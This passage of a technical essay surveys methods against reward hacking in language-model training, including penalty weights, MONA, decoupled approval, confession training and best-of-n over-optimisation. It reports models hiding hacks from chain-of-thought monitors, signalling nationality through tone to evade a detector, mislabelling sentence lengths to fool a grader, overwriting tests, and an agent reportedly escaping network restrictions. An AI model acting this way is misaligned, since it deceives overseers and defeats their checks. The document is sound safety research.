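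This did better than fixed weights, and targets 10% higher or lower did worse. But finding the targets took ten training runs and an evaluation metric that was not part of the reward, so the correction in training relied on outside evaluation. A later variant searched for the targets within one run but still needed the outside metric. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that λ could stay high for too long after the policy had met its constraint, unless they limited the influence of past updates on λ.

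*IR³* (2026) later applied the idea directly to reward hacking. It separates a learned reward into a clean part and a part associated with hacking, and one of its methods caps the second part. The multiplier λ in that method rises when hacking exceeds the cap and falls otherwise.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that a moving λ guarantees the limit only on average over training, which says little about the final policy. They use a fixed weight and charge it only for the amount above the limit:

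average r − λ × max(0, average c − d)

The best policy under this objective provably exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. With a maximum reward of 3.5 and an ε of 0.01, the guarantee requires a λ of at least 350. The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find, and the weight used in practice is moderate. The limit also applies to the average response, so an individual response can still be unsafe.

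Neither formula corrects a bad cost model. Pandit and colleagues report that the *Safe RLHF* cost model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist that picking a lock takes a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. They attribute such errors to keywords. A penalty based on that score would teach a model to avoid certain words, however carefully the developers adjusted λ.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the policy generates its answer, rather than during training, and leaves the weights unchanged. This avoids training the policy to evade the cost model, but the policy learns nothing from the correction.

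### Correction that has to continue

A model that keeps learning after release may lose what earlier correction taught it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises this argument from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects superhuman AI to require open-ended continual learning. He argues that whatever objective drives the later updates will dilute the niceness a model acquires in initial training. An evaluation might detect this loss but wouldn't reverse it.

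The essay's reply is that developers can continue alignment training alongside the other learning. People learn skills throughout their lives, often to pursue goals they chose because of their values, and this can strengthen those values. Suppose each round of learning erases 10% of what remains of a trained disposition. After 20 rounds, about 12% is left. If a correction after each round restores a fifth of whatever is missing, the disposition instead settles at about 71% of its original strength.

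That result assumes the correction stays equally effective, which Byrnes disputes. In some character training, a model generates examples of good behaviour while following a written description of its character, then learns from them. He argues that this works because current models still resemble the human text they first learned from, in which people who promise honesty are usually more honest. If everyone who promised honesty in that text had then lied, the same training would teach lying. There is therefore less reason to trust the model's own examples as its weights drift further from that starting point.

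Developers could use a judge whose weights never change, but Byrnes thinks that if the optimisation is powerful, the policy will eventually find outputs that fool the judge. If it is weak, he thinks the policy may drift so far that small corrections can't bring it back. The author takes both risks seriously but thinks that drift and correction could form a stable cycle, especially with several different judges.

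Updating the correction during training might avoid part of the dilemma. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically reads the policy's attempts and writes new penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and a judge applies them to every attempt. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. The evolving penalties allowed longer training and gave better results on the final tasks.

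Without the correction, some of the bad habits had spread to most responses, and even to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. This is good evidence against leaving a reward model uncorrected as the policy changes. It only partly answers Byrnes, because the language model can write penalties only for habits it recognises, and the judge that applies them can make mistakes. Baldo and colleagues also needed external benchmarks to show that a rising score no longer meant better answers.

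### Harm during the training run

Another argument for a corrective term in the training objective is that evaluation after training comes too late to stop habits that form during the run. If a policy begins overwriting tests at step 50 of 400, a penalty can act at the next update, while developers who wait for a final evaluation won't find the habit until 350 more steps have reinforced it. But developers who track how often the policy overwrites tests during the run, as they do to find faulty tasks, can pause training long before the end. The penalty still acts sooner and doesn't need anyone to intervene.

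Neither method prevents harm done during the attempt being evaluated. If 256 agents make attempts before an update and each can contact an outside server, all 256 may do so before the first penalty has any effect. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access. Lowering the reward afterwards can make such an action less likely in later attempts, but it can't undo a request already sent.

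Preventing the harm requires blocking the action, for example with a closed network or a check that must approve each command before it runs. If the block returns an error and lets the agent continue, the agent still receives any task reward for the rest of its work. If the block ends the attempt with a reward of zero, it also acts as a penalty in training, and the policy may learn to disguise commands from the check. Developers who want the check to stay reliable therefore have a reason to keep its verdicts out of the reward, even if they use another detector to penalise the same behaviour.

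## The case for giving the correction an objective of its own

Subtracting a penalty from the task reward still gives the policy an incentive to evade the detector. Some researchers therefore accept training on a correction, but want to design the training so that the policy can't gain task reward by defeating the correction.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, made a version of this case in 2025, arguing that process feedback and outcome feedback are each fine alone but shouldn't be mixed. He was responding to an experiment in which OpenAI trained a coding model against a detector that read its chain of thought for signs of reward hacking. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts, the model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning. With outcome feedback alone, he reasoned, a model will hack but gains nothing by concealing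 this in its chain of thought, so developers can see what it is doing. With process feedback alone, it has no test score to win by cheating. However, he doubted that process feedback alone could produce a competitive model, because he thought the model would only learn to imitate its teacher.

A commenter raised two objections, and Kokotajlo accepted both. The first was that learning to write what a teacher rates highly differs from imitating the teacher, since people can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced. The second was that process feedback, even when used alone, is unsafe if the score for a later step also reinforces earlier ones, because the policy may use an early step to make a later one easier to score well on. Process supervision in *DeepSeekMath* reinforces earlier steps in this way, giving each token credit for its own step and all later steps.

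### Cutting the link to later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to cut that link in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the high reward requires at least two steps in combination. A step ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment, so one turn of dialogue is a natural step.

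Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to increase

r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + …

Here r(i) is the reward for step i, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA sets γ to zero, which makes the optimisation short-sighted. It then adds a(i), an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task:

r(i) + a(i)

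The overseer can be a person, a reward model or even a slow research project, but it must approve each action without seeing what the action led to. An early action therefore gets credit for a plan only if the overseer can tell in advance why the plan is good. The policy may be capable of a hidden two-step hack, but training gives the first step no credit for the reward the second step will receive.

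Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a task in which Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code's score, which counted ten times as much as the tests' score, was the share of those tests it passed minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same scores for both.

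One problem in the dataset asks whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, every test is correct, and code that always returns "True" passes them all. Suppose that with more varied tests, the model's code passes only six out of ten. With γ at 1, and ignoring some small terms for format and length, the test-writing step gets this credit:

| | Varied tests | Trivial tests |
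|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests, after weighting | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit to test-writing, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit to test-writing, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests by 0.4, while MONA is neutral. Ten training runs with each method fit this pattern. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced simple tests and earned a high training reward, but its code did badly on a better set of tests, ten to twenty per problem, that the researchers had kept out of training. MONA earned less training reward, but its code did better on these held-out tests. The policy tried multi-step hacks under both methods, so MONA's better results can't be explained by its policy never having come across one.

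Being neutral about varied tests is weaker than encouraging them, though. The model presumably kept writing them because it already tended to, and a model with a weaker tendency might need an overseer who also scores coverage. The researchers also had to prompt the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve it, and they believe this affected what it explored.

Their other experiment with a language model included a detector. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, and the detector penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The model then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

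Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the detector, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA model also avoided the detector, but it scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

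The evidence doesn't support blaming the detector's penalty for the hidden signal. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still relied on tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The reward for good decisions was apparently enough to teach the model a signal that the detector missed.

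### Plans the overseer can't foresee

The drawback of MONA is that the policy can't learn a good plan unless its overseer can recognize the plan's value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would have given it little approval, and under MONA the eventual win couldn't have compensated for that. In Go, discouraging such a move would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is only a proxy, a baffling plan with a high score may be a discovery or a reward hack, and developers often can't tell which.

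How much capability MONA gives up depends on the overseer. In theory, if the overseer's approval equals the long-run value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA produces an equally good policy. If approval equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert and may do better. Kokotajlo's worry about imitation is therefore too strong, though real overseers will fall well short of this ideal.

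A small grid simulation illustrates the tradeoff. The policy is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it sees the box go in. If the policy blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. When the approval was accurate, a policy that optimised one step at a time did the task properly. When the researchers made the approval noisier, the policy had to optimise over more steps to do well, but optimising over too many led it to block the camera.

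The researchers intended MONA for future models whose strategies people can't understand. They compare training such models against a weak detector to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they would have tried better detection first.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, for example, the policy redefines run_tests() and collects the reward in the same answer. In the test-writing task, the code could similarly recognise each test and return a stored answer. Developers therefore have to keep the steps small enough to judge. The commenter who replied to Kokotajlo suggested giving the policy a private chain of thought at each step and showing the overseer only the result. A detector could then check the private reasoning for hacks within the step, without its verdicts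 entering the reward.

Approval also has to stay independent of outcomes, which rules out some convenient ways of computing it. In one version of the loan experiment, the quality of a frozen model's decision on the rewritten application determined the approval. The policy learned to convey nationality to the frozen model through tone, so the hack came back.

### Judging an action the policy didn't take

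Even under MONA, the policy can gain by influencing how the overseer judges its current action, perhaps by making a bad plan sound good. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a related problem, in which an action changes the feedback itself. Its example is a hypothetical personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings and so has an incentive to make the user easier to please.

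One remedy is for the policy to describe each action to a person, who rates it before the policy takes it. The action then can't affect its own rating, but the policy has to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. In each situation, the policy samples two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one, and the overseer rates the other. Training changes the probability of the rated action according to its rating.

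Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. The policy currently chooses each action half the time. The average ratings would be:

| Rated action | Ordinary method | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | 10 | 5 |

Under the ordinary method, the policy carries out the same action that the overseer rates, so only tampering gets the extra 10. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 arrives half the time, whichever action the overseer is rating. Both actions therefore gain 5 on average, and honest work stays ahead by 1. That lead stays the same however often the policy tampers.

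The proof for policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, is short. The update multiplies the rating by a gradient, the direction of weight change that makes the rated action more likely. That gradient always averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The tampering bonus depends on the action carried out, which is independent of the rated action, so the bonus adds noise to individual updates but contributes nothing to the average update. A version for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, must also correct for rating some actions more often than others, or it can still settle on tampering.

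The overseer doesn't need to recognise tampering for this to work, which is an advantage over a detector. But the proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. If it added 10 only to the ratings of tampering, tampering would average 5 in the example and honest work 1. Honest work would stay ahead only if the policy tampered less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of influence don't fit their assumption. Manipulating a user probably doesn't, because the user may come to approve specifically of the manipulation.

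In a simulated 3D world, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed well on the task. The approval in those experiments was synthetic and accurately reflected the long-term value of each action. A human overseer would have to work out the consequences of an action the agent may never take, much as under MONA. In the coding example, the overseer would have to judge the program by reading it, because running it to score it would also run any new definition of run_tests().

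### A report with a separate reward

MONA and decoupled approval both aim to change what the policy does. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a method that instead trains a model to report what it has done. After the model answers the user, a system message asks it for a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything the model was unsure about (OpenAI, *How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025).

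A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. In the coding example, the model would earn 3.5 points for overwriting the tests whether or not it later admitted it, but admitting it would increase the reward for the confession. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a summary from the Center for AI Safety, reports that confession training ran 25% of the time. The researchers used different examples for it than for training on the tasks themselves.

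OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, apparently to mislead the grader, then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That total includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported is higher. It would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%. OpenAI attributes almost all these failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, rather than to attempts to mislead.

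A further experiment tested whether the model would learn to fool the judge that scored its confessions. The researchers used a weak, easily fooled model to judge both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answers looked better to the weak judge but got worse according to a stronger evaluator. The confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure to follow instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that satisfies the judge. This resembles Nanda's argument that training will favour honesty when evasion is harder to learn. The result is encouraging, but the experiments used little computation and data by the standards of frontier training, and it might change with more.

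Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, so developers may be tempted to penalise whatever the model admits. ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions, like other monitoring tools, could stop working if developers did this. If the penalty also affected the reward for the confession, the model would have a direct reason to lie.

Separate rewards for the answer and the confession don't guarantee separate effects, because the same weights produce both. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, researchers penalised only a model's answers, using a detector that never saw the reasoning before them, and the reasoning still became less informative. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Following Mowshowitz's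 rule of training only on outputs can therefore still damage the chain of thought.

One remedy, which Kokotajlo had proposed earlier, uses separate models for the reasoning and the answer. Another applies each reward more narrowly to the part of the text it is meant to train. Compared with regular training, the two remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, with equal or better task performance.

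### When two rewards conflict

Kokotajlo's advice not to mix feedback may be too broad. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) propose a way to predict, before training, which mixtures will make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. They divide the reward into two terms, one that depends only on the final output and one that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The first term shapes the computation the model needs to do, and the second shapes what it writes while doing it. The effect of combining them depends on whether a chain of thought can score well on the second term and still describe that computation.

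| Relation between the rewards | Example of a reward for the reasoning text | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | A penalty for mentioning a hack, when hacking earns output reward | Harder |
| Orthogonal | A reward for writing in capital letters | No change |
| Aligned | A reward for sound reasoning steps that lead to better answers | Easier |

A model that has to write in capitals can still say in capitals that it is about to overwrite the tests. But if training penalizes mentioning the hack, the model can get both rewards only by hacking without saying so.

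Kaufmann and colleagues tested the predictions on two tasks. In one, the model inserted backdoors into code, and they checked whether its reasoning revealed this. In the other, it tracked a series of coin flips to work out the final state, and they checked whether its reasoning showed the intermediate states. A conflicting reward in the coin-flip task penalised long reasoning, which led the model to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret reliably.

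Monitoring became much less effective after training with conflicting rewards but remained effective with orthogonal or aligned ones. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise. The researchers suggest that models have a strong tendency to reason openly, and that overcoming it takes a lot of training pressure. This could explain why models in some earlier experiments didn't hide their reasoning even when given a reason to. The results support the warning about conflicting rewards better than the prediction that aligned rewards make monitoring easier, since monitoring could remain effective without becoming easier.

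The framework assumes that the chain of thought starts out transparent and contains the reasoning the model needs for the task. It does not cover hacks simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. Developers also have to know what earns a high output reward. For example, a penalty for mentioning test overwriting conflicts with the output reward if the overwrite works, but not if the developers load the genuine tests after the model's code. Developers who don't know that a hack exists can therefore misclassify a pair of rewards.

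*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that a reward for legible reasoning is roughly orthogonal to most output rewards, while a penalty for reasoning about hacks conflicts with them. The author is also fairly comfortable with the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model on examples whose reasoning and answers both follow written safety rules. The reasoning and answers in those examples are at least meant to agree. The author admits that this argument is vague, and working out how such training signals interact will often take judgement as well as knowledge of the task.

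### Correcting with a second model

If the effects of a correction spread through a shared set of weights, developers can put the correction in separate weights. "Add, don't replace", a short proposal from July 2025, starts with a model that a detector flags for misbehaviour 5% of the time. Developers keep using that model and train a correction for the flagged cases, instead of training the model against the detector.

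In one version, after a flagged action, developers add a message asking the model to try again without misbehaving. They train the second attempt against the detector and exclude the first from the update. This training could still change first attempts, because the same model produces both. If it did, the flag rate for first attempts would fall below 5%, and the developers would know that the separation had failed.

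The other version puts the correction in a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. They train the LoRA against the detector, but leave it off when the model makes its first attempt. If the detector flags that attempt, they switch the LoRA on and the model tries again. The original weights never change, so the detector should keep flagging 5% of first attempts on similar tasks.

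Out of 1,000 requests, about 50 would then go to the corrected model. Some of its attempts might contain misbehaviour it had learned to hide from the detector, but developers would know which 50 requests to examine closely. If they replaced the original model with the corrected one instead, hidden misbehaviour could appear in any of the 1,000 answers, and they would no longer have flags showing which ones to check.

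The proposal includes no experiments, and any misbehaviour the detector misses on the first attempt goes uncorrected because it never reaches the second model. If the original model keeps training on a task reward that favours hacking, it may hack more often, leaving more for the second model to correct. The detector also has to check each attempt before it takes effect, because a second attempt can't undo an action such as sending an email.

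## Does selecting finished outputs avoid over-optimisation?

Developers who don't want to train against a score can instead use it to choose among finished outputs, as in best-of-n sampling. The policy then can't learn to fool the scorer, but it may already produce a few outputs that do so by chance, and sampling more outputs makes finding one more likely.

In the coding example, suppose one attempt in 1,000 at a hard problem is correct and one in 100 overwrites the tests. Both earn the full 3.5 points. A user who takes a single attempt gets an overwrite 1% of the time. A user who takes the highest-scoring of 16 attempts, choosing at random between ties, gets one about 15% of the time. With 500 attempts, the chance rises to about 91%, although the policy hasn't changed.

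### How hard selection pushes

KL divergence, which many training objectives use to penalise drift, can also measure selection. Best-of-n shifts probability towards high-scoring outputs, and its distance from the original policy is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. The derivation ranks all possible outputs by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to fall at any rank u, and the best of n draws has a probability density of n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u for these draws is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

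The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. Drawing about 60 times as many samples therefore moves the output distribution only about three times as far.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this formula in the experiment that shaped most later work on the subject. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

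best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with a new experiment up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples. The number of samples required therefore limits how much damage selection can do. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

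This doesn't mean selection gives better answers. Reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher than best-of-n's.

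The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy directly on preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits them well.

Selection and training are also mathematically similar. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is a tilted policy, which multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential function of its score and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that best-of-n almost reproduces this policy when the number of samples is drawn at random from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are uniformly distributed, this method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted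 policy's at the same average score.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit that applies to both. In their model, an optimised policy can improve true quality by at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, increasing M from 10,000 to 100 million raises the second limit by about 40%.

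In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance for both best-of-n and tilted policies. On this evidence, selection is a weaker form of the same optimisation, mainly because generating many samples takes a lot of compute.

### A threshold and a maximum

Developers can also accept the first output that scores above a fixed threshold. The pressure then depends only on the share of outputs that pass, however many attempts the developers need, whereas with best-of-n it grows with n. The KL divergence for a threshold is ln(1/share). In MacDermott's accept-or-reject example, where 18% of trained models pass the test, the divergence is about 1.7 nats, slightly less than for best-of-16. A stricter threshold that accepts only the top sixteenth of outputs has a divergence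 of 2.77 nats, which is more than best-of-16.

How much the pressure hurts depends on the scorer's errors. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the average share of a gain in score that is real:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error have equal variances, half the apparent gain is always illusory. When quality has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 16 outputs scores about 2.5 above average, but its quality is only about 1.25 above average. For the best of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. More selection therefore still produces better outputs, whether it keeps every output above a threshold or only the highest-scoring one, so errors of this kind can't explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from outputs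 unlike any in the proxy's training data.

Scoring errors can also cause trouble when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed and true quality isn't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

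For an illustration, keep quality normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the chance of an error larger than x be 1/x³ for every x above 1. The average quality of accepted outputs, relative to an unselected one, would then be:

| Share of outputs accepted | Normal error, equal variance | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.0001% | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when quality and error are independent and the error has the heavier tail, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. Nearly every output that passes a very strict threshold does so because of a huge error, and its quality is close to average. If the errors are light-tailed enough and quality has no upper bound, average quality instead rises without limit.

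Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether their errors were heavy-tailed. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But they warn that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, and that later sources of reward may behave differently. A moderate threshold is safer for developers who don't know how their scorer's errors are distributed, because it never favours the most extreme score.

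That safety disappears if developers apply a threshold and then pick the highest-scoring output that passes. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this combination in simulated robots. A robot policy proposed several short sequences of movements, and the researchers used a second simulator, to which they had added errors, to predict how safe and how useful each would be.

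One test used a faulty simulator to discard every candidate movement it predicted to be unsafe, then chose the most useful of the rest. This method picked an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates per decision, and 161 times with 75 candidates at the same decisions. A larger pool contains more unsafe movements that the filter misses, and some of them score very well on the task. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed would have avoided this increase, because the chance of picking a missed one wouldn't depend on the size of the pool.

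### More candidates, worse answers

With weaker scorers, selection can go wrong long before the thousands of samples that Gao and colleagues' curves may suggest. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree. Performance got worse once the number of samples exceeded 16.

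Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a small reward model to select answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model. They also tried a correction for atypical answers. A second network learned to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so a large prediction error was a sign that an answer was unusual. The corrected score subtracted a multiple of that error, which they call caution. The table gives accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard).

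| Task | Selection by | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| BBH-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BBH-Hard | Reward model with caution | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BBH-Hard | Caution alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

Caution clearly helps, but on BBH-Hard the best method chose the most typical answer without using the reward model's score, so correcting the score couldn't fully make up for a reward model that was inaccurate on the task. The network had been trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, which makes its success on the other tasks more impressive.

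Selecting from more candidates doesn't always reach a visible point where results start to get worse. Across all 60 of Khattar and colleagues' tasks and the three kinds of simulator error, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An error-free simulator would have raised it to 49.8%. Safety violations fell only from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the error-free simulator.

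The pooled average hid sharp declines on some tasks. In one group of tasks near human hands, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked this group because it showed the effect, and each percentage comes from only 50 attempts. Still, a developer who saw only the average would have concluded that more candidates were better everywhere.

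One remedy is to stop at the value of n where true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues give a theorem that would make this peak easy to find, but it is too broad as stated. They claim that, for best-of-n and several related methods, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Suppose outputs are good if their scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. A single draw is good 40% of the time. Best-of-3 raises this to 61%, best-of-60 lowers it to 6%, and best-of-1,000 raises it again to 63%. The theorem needs a further condition, for instance that true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

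Where that condition holds, the researchers' tuning method can locate the peak from a sample of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer kind of selection, which usually picks a high-scoring output but not always the highest. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong only for the 5% of outputs it scored highest, soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more samples. When a proxy conflicted with true quality across the whole range of outputs, the best setting ignored the proxy.

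Softer selection also modestly helped Khattar and colleagues' robots. With 75 candidates and a simulator that underestimated the arm's response, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. It made little difference when the predicted positions of objects had random noise, and no single setting was best for every error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that best-of-n is suboptimal in general, and proposes a more pessimistic algorithm.

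Tuning n or the softness of selection requires some measure of true quality, such as a stronger judge that is impractical to run on every output. Keeping the proxy out of training therefore doesn't remove the need for a second evaluator. The same applies to a process reward model that ranks solutions by their steps.

### Staying close to a reference policy

If training and selection exploit the same errors, the obvious in-loop remedy is to limit how far training moves the policy. The KL penalty does this, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty's strength, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

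In theory, a KL penalty can fail much worse. A policy could copy the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise write an output that scores 10,000 and that the reference model writes once in a million attempts. The average score would rise by about 100, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2 selection. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

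They found nothing like this in the reward model they attacked. The best output from their search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. An upper limit on the reward also prevents the extreme case. The coding reward has such a limit, but a model can reach it by overwriting the tests.

How developers apply the penalty also matters. They can periodically reset the reference to the current policy, which lets the policy move further from where it started. In theory, this should produce the same final policy as a single run with a weaker penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the reward model's scores were roughly the same, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper suggests that the difference comes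 from the path training takes, since the theory describes only the final policy.

In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw and his co-authors replace the KL penalty with a different measure of distance. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward as long as the agent follows a reference policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising this proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference policy earned. They then use this definition to derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound rises with the proxy reward and falls as the policy moves away from the reference, and training can maximise it without knowing the true reward.

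The distance in this bound compares how often each policy reaches a given combination of situation and action (its occupancy measure), while the usual penalty compares only the probabilities of its actions. A slight change in steering at every step can take a boat somewhere it has never been, even though each action still looks normal.

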